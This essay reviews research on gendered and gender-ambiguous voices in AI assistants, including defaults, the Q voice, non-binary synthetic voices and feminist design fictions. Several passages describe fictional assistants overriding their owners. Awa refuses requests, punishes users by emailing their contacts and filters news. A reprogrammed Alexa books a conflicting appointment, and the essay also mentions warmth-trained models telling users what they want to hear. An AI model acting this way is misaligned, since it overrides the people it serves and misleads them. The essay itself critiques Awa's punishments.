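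The temperaments in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* resemble those of Samsung's "chipper" female and "assertive" male voices, which the UNESCO report criticised. OpenAI doesn't state the voices' genders, but its descriptions would repeat the stereotype if the "cheerful" or "upbeat" voices were women's and the "direct" and "confident" ones men's. Anybody can check this by playing the nine samples.

### Why defaults matter

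People setting up a phone usually want to make a call, not compare voices. They may take the preset voice as the maker's recommendation or never learn that there are others. Most people therefore end up with the default voice without being persuaded to choose it, and offering other voices in the settings makes less difference than it might seem.

Companies know how many people switch voices but have said little about it. Ward wrote that people are often surprised to find they "don't always stick with" the voice they have been using, but gave no figure. Abercrombie and colleagues counted pronouns and found that users seldom called Siri or Google Assistant "he", although both offered male voices. This is a rough hint that few people switched, though some users with a male-voiced Siri may have kept writing "she" because of the name.

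To see how much this matters, suppose that 60 of every 100 customers would pick a woman's voice if asked, but only ten of the 100, with the same preferences as the rest, ever open the settings menu.

| Company's policy | Customers who hear a woman | Customers with a voice they would not have picked |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's voice by default | 96 | 36 |
| Random voice | 51 | 45 |
| Choice at set-up | 60 | 0 |

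Under the first policy, the company could report from its records that 96 per cent of customers use the female voice, although a fairly modest majority prefers it. Under the second, the records would show an even split, which would be just as misleading. Only a choice at set-up reveals what people want, and only if they listen to the voices before choosing. Apple has presumably been collecting these choices since 2021, and publishing them could do more to test the industry's claim about customers' preferences than the statements of 2017 and 2018 did.

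Which policy is best depends on what is wrong with the female default. According to Calvin Lai's account in the UNESCO report, the harm comes from how often people hear a woman's voice answering orders. If so, Google's random assignment does best in the example, though it gives nearly half the customers a voice they wouldn't have chosen. If the harm is that a company presents service as a woman's job, Apple's policy also addresses it, because the company no longer chooses the voice. The choice between the policies raises Bardzell's difficulty about advocacy again, since Google's overrules customers and Apple's may leave most of them with a female servant.

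### A male voice and a request for a female one

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) describes how Brennan and Cheong's team designed an AI agent to facilitate live and hybrid events. After several rounds of design, the team settled on an agent that presented as male and had a male synthetic voice. A faculty member then asked whether they could offer a female voice as an alternative.

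Brennan and Cheong saw a problem with the seemingly fair request that two agents share one personality and differ only in voice. An organiser then can't choose between them by how they behave, only by which gender the organiser would rather hear in that role. Brennan and Cheong warn that a voice toggle can turn a design decision into "a referendum on gender". Listeners may also hear two different personalities, because a voice alone is enough to trigger stereotypes about competence, as Nass's experiments found.

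They proposed giving any second agent a different personality, so that people would have something else to choose by. But designers asked for a female character might make her warmer, more deferential or more accommodating, which would build the stereotype into the agent's behavior as well as its voice. A warmer agent might also be worse at its job. Brennan and Cheong cite a 2026 study in *Nature*, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

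Neither option is safe without some way of measuring behaviour, so they suggest a test. Designers write two descriptions of the agent that differ only in one cue about its gender. They give both versions the same 15 prompts, on matters such as emotional support and ethical judgement, and score the answers on five scales, one of which runs from collaborative to authoritative. If the scores differ, the cue has changed the behaviour. The test would catch a model that becomes more deferential merely because its instructions call it a woman. However, none of the scales measures warmth, so a friendlier female version might pass unless it was also less authoritative. The test also doesn't measure how users respond, and they may treat the two versions differently even if both behave the same way.

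Brennan and Cheong's other work in the paper suggests that distinct characters are harder to make than they sound. They built seventeen on the same model and compared a sceptical one with an earnest one. When asked how to give honest feedback on a friend's weak novel, the two sounded quite different but gave nearly the same advice. The sceptic mainly added that a harder conversation was worth having if the stakes were high. Each character answered each prompt only once, in one long conversation, so the comparison is an illustration rather than a measurement. Still, the event team could have written a second personality and ended up with only another difference in manner.

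The claim that gender becomes the only basis for choice is a little too strong. Voices also differ in pitch, accent and clarity, and someone with high-frequency hearing loss may understand a lower voice better. Gender matters most to the choice when there is only one voice of each gender. On Siri in 2021, a person who wanted a woman's voice had two options and needed some other reason to pick one. Adding voices is an easy way to make the choice less about gender.

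A menu would not have solved everything for the event team, though. Menus are usually defended as respecting each user's preference, but an organiser chooses for the whole audience, so most listeners would have had no say. Refusing the request would not have been neutral either. Brennan and Cheong concede that their male default "was itself a gendered choice".

Amazon's design for Alexa+ offers one way to avoid the dilemma. Customers choose the style separately from the voice, so they can pair a male voice with the Sweet style or a female voice with the Brief style, and Amazon doesn't have to decide which gender should sound warm. Customers can still choose stereotypical pairings.

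### Taste and service

Gruber thought an explicit choice at set-up was the right answer because it took the question of cultural bias "out of the equation". It is certainly better than the old default. Apple no longer tells every new American customer that a helper is a woman, and customers who want a woman's voice can still choose one.

Critics argue that the change does too little. The Conversation's article accepts that dropping the default weakens the immediate association of Siri with women. But it argues that the assistant still does what Strengers and Kennedy call "wifework", that the language models behind it can be biased whatever voice it uses, and that women held only 26 per cent of leadership roles in Apple's research and development. *Some Things You Can Ask Me* (Costa, 2024), a doctoral thesis in design, compared Alexa, Cortana, Google Assistant and Siri in 2019, 2021 and 2023.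 It finds that offering more voices and more customisation tends in practice to reinforce traditional ideas of gender. A menu of two male and two female voices still presents male and female as the only possibilities.

Much of this criticism is that Apple changed only the voice. Apple could let users choose a voice and also hire more women. The charge that a menu turns a question of design into a matter of taste is harder to answer. Once customers choose the voice, a company can answer any criticism by saying that people get the voice they asked for, even when years of female assistants have shaped what they ask for. The company still decides which voices to offer. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* says that an internal team made the final selection of the first five voices, and customers chose from those.

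Apple could apply Bardzell's idea of self-disclosure by adding a sentence to the set-up screen saying that Siri used to have a woman's voice by default in most languages, and why Apple changed this. This would be a modest improvement. Customers would know that the choice involved more than which voice they liked, and could still choose a woman's voice.

Outsiders can test some of this without Apple's help by repeating a count that Abercrombie and colleagues published months after Apple removed the default. They found that Siri's users mostly called it "she". If "she" is much less common in posts from 2026, the voice mattered more than the critics allowed. If its use has hardly changed, users probably say "she" mainly because of Siri's name and role, and the voice was just the easiest part for Apple to change.

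## Q and other voices meant to be neither male nor female

All four American voices that Apple offered in 2021 sounded male or female. In 2019, a team in Copenhagen had proposed an alternative called Q, which they advertised as the first genderless voice for voice assistants. In their promotional video, they asked viewers to share the voice with Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### How Q was made

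The Copenhagen office of Virtue, an advertising agency owned by the media company Vice, came up with Q in July 2018 without a commission, then recruited a linguist, a sound designer and other specialists. Virtue's own awards entry on Love the Work (2019) gives a production budget of $3,000. Copenhagen Pride became the official partner on 31 January 2019, two weeks after the last listening test, and its head of communication confirmed that "we didn't brief Virtue". The agency launched Q on 11 March at SXSW, a technology and music festival in Texas.

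The sound designer, Nis Nørgaard, recorded several people reading the same sentences at the same speed to see if he could merge their voices into an average one. He told Simon (2019), in *Inclusive presence*, that this proved too difficult. Instead, he chose one speaker whose voice already lay between what people expect of a man and of a woman, and altered it. He aimed for a pitch between 145 and 175 hertz, which the team considered neutral based on its research. Nørgaard found the work delicate because listeners notice when a voice's pitch has been artificially shifted.

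He made four versions, which listeners rated on a scale from 1 (male) to 5 (female). According to MacLellan (2019), in *This is what a genderless AI voice sounds like*, 50 per cent of listeners heard the winning voice as neutral, 26 per cent as masculine and 24 per cent as feminine. Other accounts include Dezeen's *Q is the world’s first gender-neutral voice technology* and a page by Q's research adviser, Carpenter, in *Q for Pride*. The accounts differ on whom the team recorded and who listened.

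| Account | People recorded | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| MacLellan | 24, identifying as male, female, transgender or gender fluid | 4,500 |
| Simon | Two dozen, identifying as male, female, transgender or non-binary | 4,500 in Europe |
| Love the Work | Two dozen, all transgender or non-binary | 4,600, across several versions |
| Carpenter | Six, identifying as male, female, transgender or non-binary | More than 4,600 non-binary people aged 25 to 40 in Denmark, the UK and Venezuela |
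| Dezeen | Five | More than 4,600 across Europe |

Carpenter's description of the listeners is the hardest to believe, since finding 4,600 non-binary people in three countries within a few weeks would have been very difficult on that budget. The agency's claim that a majority heard Q as neutral is slightly too strong, as the reported figure is exactly half. The agency's timeline lists three surveys, so the total of 4,600 probably includes people who heard only earlier versions. The timeline also dates the final voice to 8 February, three weeks after the last survey, so listeners may never have rated the exact voice that the agency released.

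In 2019 the agency said it was talking to one of the four big companies about using Q. *Nonbinary Voices for Digital Assistants* (Längle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2024) notes that no commercial assistant had adopted it by June 2024. The team had made Q from recorded sentences, so a company would still have had to turn it into text-to-speech software that could say anything. Ask Stig Kistvad, a trans man who lent his voice to the project, had told Simon he found it hard to imagine a gender-neutral voice becoming a default within five years.

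### Why a middle pitch is not enough

The pitch of a voice depends on its fundamental frequency, the number of times per second the vocal folds open and close. *Breaking the Binary* (De Cet, Obaid and Torre, 2025), a review of 36 papers that used voices meant to be neither male nor female, gives the usual range as 80 to 165 hertz for masculine voices and 145 to 275 hertz for feminine ones. These ranges overlap, but listeners can often tell a man from a woman even when both speak at 150 hertz.

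One reason is resonance. The throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies of the sound from the vocal folds and weaken others. Men's vocal tracts are longer on average, so they strengthen lower frequencies and make the voice sound darker at any pitch.

Längle and colleagues give the average pitch of adult voices as 220 hertz for women and 120 for men. People hear pitch in ratios, so the halfway point is about 162 hertz, roughly five semitones from each average and well inside Q's range. The vocal tract behaves roughly like a tube closed at one end, whose lowest resonance is the speed of sound divided by four times its length. If sound travels at 350 metres per second, a tube of 17.5 centimetres, about right for a man, has its lowest resonance at 500 hertz, while one of 15 centimetres, about right for a woman, has it at 583.

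| Voice | Pitch | Lowest resonance |
|---|---|---|
| Man, unaltered | 120 Hz | 500 Hz |
| Man, only the pitch raised | 162 Hz | 500 Hz |
| Woman, unaltered | 220 Hz | 583 Hz |
| Woman, only the pitch lowered | 162 Hz | 583 Hz |
| Woman, recording slowed down | 162 Hz | 430 Hz |
| Pitch and resonance both halfway | 162 Hz | 540 Hz |

If a designer changes only the pitch of a man's and a woman's voice, bringing both to 162 hertz, listeners will still tend to hear a high-voiced man and a low-voiced woman. Slowing down the woman's recording lowers the resonance as well as the pitch, and the resonance drops to that of a tube 20 centimetres long, longer than most men's vocal tracts. To make a voice that sounds between male and female, the designer has to adjust pitch and resonance separately.

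Several research teams in the review adjusted only the pitch of a voice. One lowered a woman's voice from 168 to 153 hertz. Another lowered a feminine Google voice by three semitones, which would take a 220-hertz voice only to 185 hertz.

Average pitch also doesn't capture intonation, the way pitch rises and falls within a sentence. De Cet and colleagues measured two ambiguous voices that averaged 143 and 158 hertz, and the pitch of the second varied by more than twice as much. Q's makers also treated a sharp "s" and drawn-out vowels as feminine, and a muted "s" and clipped vowels as masculine. These speech habits differ between languages, so a voice that is ambiguous in English may not be ambiguous in Japanese.

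Voices with different mixtures of these cues can seem similarly ambiguous. In a pilot test, 180 people in Britain rated three of the voices in the review as about equally ambiguous. All three had a middling pitch, but De Cet and colleagues classed one as feminine in resonance and masculine in "weight" (how heavy or light a voice sounds), one as masculine in resonance and feminine in weight, and one as feminine in both. The labels are rough because they are based on a single sentence per voice.

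An assistant's wording can make it seem male or female even when its voice does not. For designers who want to reduce gendering, De Cet, Hope and Torre (2026), in *Queer, Nonbinary, or Ambiguous?*, recommend avoiding both nurturing phrases such as "Don't worry, I'll help" and commanding ones such as "Proceed to the next step". A plain "The process is complete" is safer. In Spanish, an assistant that says it is ready has to choose between the masculine "listo" and the feminine "lista", so they suggest "ya estoy" instead.

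### Ambiguous, not genderless

An earlier paper on phonetics and design, *Voice as a Design Material* (Sutton, Foulkes and colleagues), complained that designers of talking products had thought about little except whether a voice was clear and natural. In *Gender Ambiguous, not Genderless*, Sutton (2020) discussed Q and argued that listeners assign gender to a voice rather than find it there. They also use everything else they know about the assistant, so a genderless voice is redundant if other parts of the design lead people to hear a woman. Q and the UNESCO report on sexism in assistants came out in the same year, and she worried that people would therefore take the voice for the solution to that sexism. She wanted designers to examine every element that might suggest a gender, and to call voices like Q "gender-ambiguous".

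The pronoun counts from 2021 support her point about the other elements, since users mostly called Siri "she" and Google's Assistant "it" although both had a female voice by default.

The change from "genderless" to "ambiguous" also affects how researchers should read their results. No listener would hear a gender in a genderless voice, but an ambiguous voice may divide its listeners, with some sure they hear a man and others sure they hear a woman. Their average rating would fall near the middle of the scale even if nobody heard the voice as neutral. Q did better, but half its listeners still gave it a gender. In 2021 another team accepted a voice as ambiguous because 58 per cent of listeners heard it as male and 42 per cent as female.

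Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, tested a male, a female and an ambiguous voice on male, female and ambiguous topics. Participants rated the ambiguous voice as ambiguous overall, but their answers spread widely across the scale, and many leaned towards one gender.

Längle and colleagues had a less balanced result. They had a speech company make a German voice by altering the pitch and vowel resonances of a woman's voice. Five students judged the candidates, and the researchers used the best one. They then recruited 318 German speakers, mostly in their twenties, each of whom heard one voice answer two shopping requests. Of the 161 who heard the new voice, 65.2 per cent thought it male and 24.8 per cent neutral.

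This may reflect a fault in that voice, but Längle and colleagues also mention an experiment with Pepper, a robot whose makers deliberately left out gender-typical features. Of 50 people, 64 per cent saw it as male and 30 per cent as neutral. Perhaps people assume a man unless they notice clear signs of a woman, in which case designers would have to make a voice somewhat more feminine than the midpoint for people to hear it as neutral.

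The study also measured gender stereotypes on a seven-point scale. Listeners gave the female voice 4.56 for feminine traits, such as being gentle, and 2.53 for masculine ones. The non-binary voice scored 3.47 and 3.54, almost the same, and Längle and colleagues concluded that it did not attract gender stereotypes. But neither did the male voice, whose scores of 3.66 and 3.90 were not significantly different. Since most people heard the non-binary voice as male, the experiment may show only that these listeners stereotyped the female voice but not the other two.

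*Hearing Ambiguity* (De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues, 2025) describes a more encouraging experiment, in which people listened to a voice and drew the robot they imagined speaking in various jobs. Those who heard an ambiguous voice were less likely to draw a gendered robot than those who heard a masculine or feminine one. Sutton is right that a voice can't guarantee that listeners hear no gender, but a well-made one can make gender less prominent.

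### Apple's voice of 2022

Apple met part of the Q campaign's demand in 2022, when it added a gender-ambiguous voice for English-speaking Siri users. Mooshammer and Etzrodt describe this as an attempt to increase diversity and representation. Apple labelled the voice only with a number, which did not suggest a gender. Siri still had a woman's name, which by Sutton's argument would make some listeners more likely to call it "she".

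Companies that sell products through their voice assistants have a reason to avoid gender-ambiguous voices. *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) reports five preregistered studies with 3,684 adults. People rated products less favourably when an ambiguous voice described them than when a clearly male or female one did. The ambiguous voices made listeners uneasy, and the best explanation was that they seldom heard voices like these.

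If so, the effect should shrink as such voices become common, and the companies are partly waiting for one another. An optional voice also does not need to please everybody. In an experiment included in De Cet and colleagues' review, 26 of 65 participants preferred the ambiguous voice to a gendered one.

### Starting with non-binary people

Q's team chose a pitch range and then asked listeners whether the voice sounded neutral. Andreea Danielescu and colleagues instead based Sam, a non-binary text-to-speech voice they presented at the 2023 CHI conference, on an actor whose speech ranged between masculine and feminine. According to De Cet and colleagues, Danielescu's team recorded the actor and built several synthetic voices from the recordings. 26 non-binary people heard these and rated how non-binary and how natural each one sounded, and how comfortable they were with it representing non-binary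 people. The team revised the voice after reading their comments and repeated the survey with 25 others.

They then surveyed 1,010 people, about a tenth of whom did not identify exclusively as male or female. Men strongly preferred a masculine voice and women a feminine one. Non-binary people preferred Sam, but by a smaller margin. People generally rated Sam below the other two voices, but non-binary respondents gave it high scores for trust and intelligence. The team released Sam for anyone to use. Of the 36 papers in the review, theirs was the only one to involve non-binary and transgender people in making the voice.

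Sam did less well in a later comparison. De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues played Sam and five other ambiguous voices to 222 people in Britain, with equal numbers of men, women and non-binary people. Non-binary listeners trusted the voices less than men and women did. On a seven-point scale, Sam had the lowest average for trust (3.72) and the highest for aversion (4.46). Fable, the favourite, scored 5.34 for trust.

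Fable was the only voice with a British accent, and listeners found it by far the most human-like, so its advantage may have nothing to do with gender. Each voice spoke only one sentence, lasting about eight seconds. The experiment included no clearly male or female voices, so non-binary people may have distrusted synthetic voices in general, or these ones for being slow and flat. One non-binary participant wrote that some of the voices were too slow and off in pitch, and another asked for more accents. Half the listeners were told beforehand that the voices were ambiguous. In the paper's results section, trust was lowest among non-binary people who had not been told, but the opposite appears in its discussion section, so it is hard to draw conclusions from that comparison.

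Researchers seldom ask trans and non-binary people what they want from an assistant. Cami Rincón, Os Keyes and Corinne Cath did so in a 2021 study of their requirements for voice-activated AI. Seymour, Zhan and colleagues reviewed research on the ethics of voice assistants in *Who are CUIs Really For?* (2023) and found that only one of 85 papers with human participants had specifically recruited trans and non-binary people. They add that attempts at a "genderless" assistant can erase people who are neither male nor female, who may want to hear somebody like themselves rather than a voice without gender.

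Éva Székely, a speech researcher in Stockholm, has worked on both approaches. In 2023 she, Joakim Gustafson and Ilaria Torre described a way to average speakers using a neural text-to-speech system trained on many recordings of men and women. The system represents each speaker as a list of numbers, and averaging the lists yields a speaker in between. They then checked that gender-classification software could not easily classify the resulting voice. This method achieves what Nørgaard had hoped to do with his recordings, though the voice is still derived entirely from men and women.

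Székely has also worked with Maxwell Hope, who made synthetic voices from recordings of people whose gender is neither male nor female. Their 2025 paper suggests that some non-binary people who use speech technology may find in it a form of gender that is not quite human. This differs from the idea behind Q because these people speak through the machine.

In 2026 De Cet, Hope and Torre played four of Hope's voices to 18 non-binary Americans and asked them to label each one, without saying who the original speakers were. Of the 72 labels, 39 went beyond "male" and "female". The most common of these were "nonbinary" (nine), "any gender" (seven) and some mix of masculine and feminine (five). Even these listeners kept to "male" and "female" for the other 33, which suggests that recording non-binary people is not enough to make a voice that others hear as non-binary. De Cet and colleagues conclude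 that "ambiguous" suits a voice meant to reduce gendering, and that "nonbinary" or "queer" suits one meant to represent people.

### Many speakers in one voice

The Danish project multi'vocal built a synthetic voice from recordings of many people instead of seeking a midpoint between male and female. Its makers took a portable recording box to a rock festival and asked people there to speak into it. The Good Robot's *Re-imagining Voice Assistants with Stina Hasse Jørgensen and Frederik Juutilainen*, a podcast episode with two of the project's participants, discusses whether one voice can express several genders, ages and personalities. It also covers things that assistants cannot do, such as stutter, lisp or switch languages mid-conversation.

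Multi'vocal is closer to Bardzell's pluralism than Q is, because its makers wanted differences that a company would normally remove. Ordinary people also helped make the voice, though a festival crowd leaves out most old and housebound people. A voice that changes character may be tiring for someone who only wants to know the weather. But multi'vocal shows that the familiar assistant's even fluency and single accent are choices, as its gender is.

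### Whom the voice would serve

Q's makers hoped that one voice would both stop technology from associating service with women and recognise people who are neither men nor women. The two main objections to such voices each concern one of these hopes.

Kennedy objects that changing the voice leaves the politics of service unaddressed. MacLellan defended Q on narrower grounds. She feared that offices full of obliging software with women's voices would recall the typing pools and telephone exchanges of the last century. An ambiguous voice would weaken that association if listeners really stopped hearing a woman. Kennedy's objection is therefore a reason to expect less of the voice, but not to withhold it. It does apply to a company that changes the voice and then announces that it has dealt with sexism, which is roughly the confusion Sutton feared.

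The more serious objection is that people would come to associate non-binary people with servitude. De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues warn against giving marginalised identities to machines. Calvin Lai argues in the UNESCO report that bias grows with repeated pairings, and this would apply here too. The effect might be stronger, because most people know women in every kind of role but have met few non-binary people, so the assistant would shape more of their impression. Users who insult Alexa as a woman could also insult the new assistant as a non-binary person.

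The risk of associating non-binary people with the assistant depends on what listeners hear. If most hear a man, as in Längle's experiment, there is hardly any such association, but the voice doesn't represent non-binary people either. The better a voice represents them, the greater the risk. A company that wants an ambiguous default should therefore avoid presenting it as a non-binary character. Q's campaign presented its voice as both an ambiguous default and a non-binary character.

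The risk also depends on who controls the voice. A non-binary person who uses Sam for an avatar, or for a device that speaks on their behalf, is the one talking, and nobody is giving Sam orders. Someone who picks Sam for their own phone has at least chosen to give orders to that voice. If Sam were the default on millions of kitchen speakers, people who had never thought about the voice would be giving it orders. Danielescu and colleagues asked non-binary people whether they were comfortable with Sam representing them. Before making such a voice its default, a company would need to ask them whether they were comfortable with strangers ordering it about.

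## Two fictional assistants from the Intimate Futures project

AYA and U are fictional assistants from a Danish research project called Intimate Futures. They exist only in short videos, and their designers did not propose them as products, whereas Q's makers hoped that a company would adopt their voice. AYA talks back when a woman calls it hot. U is part of a smart toilet and advises its owner on birth control. Marie Louise Juul Søndergaard, then a doctoral student at Aarhus University, and her supervisor Lone Koefoed Hansen presented both in a 2018 conference paper, which Søndergaard (2018) reprints in her dissertation, *Staying with the Trouble through Design*.

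### Design fiction as a method

In a design fiction, designers invent a product, show it as if it were real, and tell a story about the people who live with it. The product does not have to work, since a voice actor can read an assistant's lines. The story needs a conflict so that viewers have to consider whether they would want the product and the society that goes with it. Designers use design fictions to think about what might happen to people who used a product, whereas they run usability tests to find out whether people can use a prototype.

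Researchers who use this method don't test a hypothesis. They count as results the finished story, what they learned while making it, and the questions it raises for other designers. Søndergaard and Hansen ask, for example, how an assistant could build trust and care instead of encouraging people to buy things. The videos were publicly available on Vimeo, and the paper appeared at the Designing Interactive Systems conference in Hong Kong.

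Søndergaard and Hansen chose fiction partly because companies already use it. Advertisements show assistants ordering pizza and remembering wedding anniversaries, but leave out what happens once the device is in the home. Søndergaard and Hansen also think that shared pictures of the future, which they call "collective imaginings", influence what designers build. Many of these pictures come from films. In *Blade Runner 2049*, for example, Joi is an artificial housewife who exists to please her owner. A different story might give designers something else to imitate.

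The project takes its guiding phrase, "staying with the trouble", from the feminist scholar Donna Haraway. It means dealing with a difficult problem in the present, without expecting technology to fix it or concluding that it is too late to act. Fiction suits this attitude because a story can end with its problem unsolved.

### AYA's answers

Søndergaard spent the autumn of 2017 in Kyoto, while the #MeToo movement was spreading. She had been groped on a street in Osaka, and she wanted to design something about sexual harassment. At one of her workshops, students proposed an intelligent wristband to help people harassed on commuter trains. Her supervisor in Kyoto objected that a wristband would not solve a problem rooted in culture. Søndergaard writes that for some time she could think only of solutions or of giving up.

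She and her partner then made a first version of the AYA video in two hours. A woman tries out the remark "Hey AYA, you're hot!" and gets answers such as "Sending 'You are hot' to your mother", "I wish I could say the same about you" and "Shut up, asshole". Other answers are sympathetic or educational. Søndergaard and Hansen say that some of the answers are themselves problematic, and they leave viewers to decide which is best.

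This comes close to what Bardzell meant by advocacy, since the designers oppose harassment without claiming to know the right reply. It also serves self-disclosure, because viewers who hear several answers to the same remark can see that somebody has to choose among them. Someone who insults a real assistant hears only one answer and may assume that such machines just talk that way.

Choosing a response is difficult because, as Søndergaard points out, acceptable responses to harassment differ greatly between Denmark and Japan and depend on who else is present. The joke about the mother also requires the assistant to have access to its owner's contacts. A company that built such an assistant would create a device that could send private remarks, including misheard ones, to relatives.

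### U and the unwanted pregnancy

U came from a workshop in which eight international students, aged 23 and 24, each helped design an assistant for a personal problem. One group proposed a toilet that would monitor hormones, nutrients and drugs. "You don't invite anyone to the toilet", one member said, so they gave it a friendly voice and a sense of humour.

Søndergaard filmed the story in her own bathroom in Kyoto. A young woman, Tomoko, relies on U as her birth control for about three months. U tracks her bodily fluids, predicts when she will bleed, recommends food and cheers when her body does well. She asks it whether she should use protection. On day 93 she finds out she is pregnant, although she had told U she did not want to be.

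Søndergaard and Hansen leave open whether this was an ordinary error. The data behind U's predictions might reflect an assumption that women like Tomoko want children, or U might have calculated that she ought to have them. The video is set in Japan, where the birth rate is low and the pressure to have children is strong. The scenario was also plausible in 2018, because Germany had recently approved an algorithmic tracking device as birth control.

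Tomoko could not tell from one pregnancy which explanation was right. To find out, a researcher would need records that only the company would have, from thousands of women who had all told the system they did not want a child. The system can mislabel a fertile day as safe or a safe day as fertile. If it made the first error more often for women whose age and circumstances resembled those of mothers, it would have learned the assumption.

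Embodiment is the most obvious quality in U, which deals with menstruation and contraception, subjects most assistants avoid. U also fails at self-disclosure, because Tomoko cannot see what kind of woman it takes her to be. The story is ecological too, because it leads viewers to wonder about the government and the companies outside the bathroom.

Søndergaard and Hansen held a workshop with three people with physical disabilities who relied on human assistants. One had 25 assistants in rotation and saved her computer problems for the day when the one who understood computers came. She could not get some of them to stop talking, and said that she was the one who listened. Another participant practised turning down help politely. Their experiences show how much tact it takes to receive help, which people who think of an assistant as a perfect servant may overlook. The participants had a larger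 role in the research than in the finished videos, neither of which takes up their experience directly.

When Fessler tested Siri and its rivals in 2017, she could record only the lines that companies had written, whereas the AYA video lets viewers hear lines that companies could have written but did not. An auditor who checked U's wording would find no fault, since U is friendly throughout and the harm comes from a prediction. But the designers invented the pregnancy, so the fiction can only suggest what to check and is not evidence of how often such systems fail.

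### Awa, the assistant that may refuse

In *Assistants With Attitude* (2019), Rachel Max, then at Goldsmiths in London, describes Awa, a female assistant that may do what its owner asks if asked nicely, though even saying "please" doesn't guarantee it. After sexual or harassing remarks, Awa becomes unavailable until it receives a sincere apology, and for severe offences it emails an account of the event to all the offender's contacts. It can also decide whether its owner should hear the news.

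Max built a small white speaker that resembles Amazon's Echo, with rainbow lights instead of the blue that most commercial assistants use. It could not hold a conversation, so Max triggered the lights with a phone app and added the voice to the video afterwards. The Toronto artist Nadine Lessio, whose work Max discusses, reprogrammed a real Alexa. In one piece, Alexa argues against appointments that would take its owner out of the house, then gives in and books a conflicting one called "Hang Out with Alexa".

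Max thinks voice assistants are hard to make feminist because they obey their owners and have no opinions of their own. On this view, Alexa's stated belief in gender equality is just a line that somebody wrote. Awa has no opinions of its own either, since its refusals follow Max's script. Max describes Awa as having agency, but also writes that it "appears to have choice".

Awa's punishments are the weakest part of the idea. Awa would sometimes mishear people and punish them for things they had not said. A user who cannot reach a light switch would have to stay in the dark until their apology sounded sincere enough. AYA objects but leaves the user in control of the device, which seems the better design.

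Some products now withdraw from abusive users, as Awa does. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several assistants in 48 conversations each, in which the abuse escalated while the task was harmless. A "hard disengagement" meant that the assistant said it would not continue and offered no way to resume. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 24 of its 48 conversations, and four other configurations never did. Awa's demand for an apology would not count, because it tells the user how to resume.

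### Would people accept an assertive assistant?

In *Do Men Have No Need for "Feminist" Artificial Intelligence?*, Moradbakhti, Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022) had 282 people in Germany and Austria watch a two-minute video of an AI finance coach. The coach had a female or male voice and either high or low agency, meaning the capacity to act without instructions. The low-agency coach said "I can help you to manage deposits". The high-agency coach said it would connect to the customer's account by itself and take care of everything. The researchers called the high-agency female coach the "feminist" version.

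Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how far the coach would satisfy their need for autonomy, the feeling of being in control of their own actions. These were the men's averages:

| Voice | Low agency | High agency |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 2.96 | 2.17 |
| Male | 2.95 | 2.72 |

Men felt significantly less in control with the high-agency female coach than with any of the others. Women's ratings did not differ significantly, though on average they liked that coach best. The men's objection was therefore partly to the female voice, because they minded software that takes over much less when it had a man's voice.

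No version made people significantly more or less willing to use the coach, and average willingness was only 2.20 out of 5. Moradbakhti and colleagues argue for an indirect effect, in which men felt less in control and so wanted the coach less. They estimate this loss at about 0.6 of a point when the female coach acted by itself, but other influences offset some of it, leaving a net difference of about 0.4. With roughly 40 men watching each version, a difference that small is hard to distinguish from chance.

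The coach was also assertive in a different way from AYA. It took charge of people's money, and nobody insulted it. A man might dislike an assistant that takes charge of his money and still accept one that objects to abuse.

Katie Winkle and colleagues tested a situation closer to AYA's, using a robot that presented as a woman. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises their experiment, in which Swedish high-school students watched a video of a man telling the robot to shut up because girls belong in the kitchen. Depending on the version, the robot refused to respond, replied aggressively, or argued that gender-balanced teams build better robots. Girls found the robot that argued significantly more credible, while boys rated all three about the same. Boys who heard the argument also agreed less that girls find computer science harder, but this result did not recur with adults.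 Lima and Morisseau cite the study as showing that such robots reduce boys' bias, which overstates its findings.

These students were onlookers, and people may react differently when the assistant corrects them. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) reports on chatbots that challenged people's own decisions, for example about spending money or not voting. Some participants called the chatbot "snarky" or "rude", and one complained that it "was not doing what I asked it to do". Even a mild limit can provoke abuse. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a robot with a feminine voice in a cathedral, which ended conversations that kept straying from the building. When it ended one group's conversation, a visitor called it "a whore".

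None of this shows that people would reject AYA. Its most aggressive answers might do badly, since polite refusals were the replies that consistently scored well with Cercas Curry and Rieser's raters in 2019. Answers that give a reason have better support, at least among bystanders.

Søndergaard and Max also assume that the way people speak to assistants affects how they treat others. Brigham Young University's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019) reports that two researchers there surveyed and observed 274 people and found no sign that assistants were making adults ruder. But a study that Moradbakhti and colleagues cite found that after using a female-sounding assistant, people expected quicker help from female subordinates and penalised their mistakes more harshly. Both results could be true, because general politeness might stay the same while people treated women at work worse.

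### Still a woman, still an assistant

AYA is assertive, but it still presents a woman whom people order about, and it still answers to its name. Søndergaard replies that she gave AYA a female voice and a pink light on purpose. People expect a woman in a helping role to be kind and passive, and a man's voice could not contradict that expectation in the same way.

This works in a video that consists entirely of AYA's retorts, but it would work less well in a product. If only about 4 per cent of conversations contain sexually explicit remarks, as in Cercas Curry and Rieser's estimate, AYA would sound like any other obliging female assistant in the rest.

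For U, the designers first chose the voice of a warm older woman, then a younger one, and then questioned why they had assumed a woman at all. They lowered the pitch of the recording and judged the result more androgynous, but they report no test with listeners. Research on ambiguous voices shows that changing pitch alone seldom makes a voice sound androgynous. U also remains a caring friend to whom Tomoko entrusts her most private data, and Woods thinks feminine personas serve the companies behind them in this way.

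Lima and Morisseau object to equating a machine with a harassed woman, and cite the example of Miquela, a computer-generated Instagram influencer. In 2019 "she" posted a video about being sexually harassed, and critics accused its makers of exploiting real suffering. Søndergaard links AYA to #MeToo but does not present it as a victim. She used AYA's answers to work out what she would say herself and what she would advise her sister to do.

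The other main criticism is that the videos may not have changed any product. Søndergaard would say that critics misunderstand the videos' purpose. In a manifesto in her dissertation, she tells designers to respond to trouble instead of offering solutions, arguing that today's solutions become tomorrow's problems. She and Hansen wanted viewers to reflect and designers to question their assumptions.

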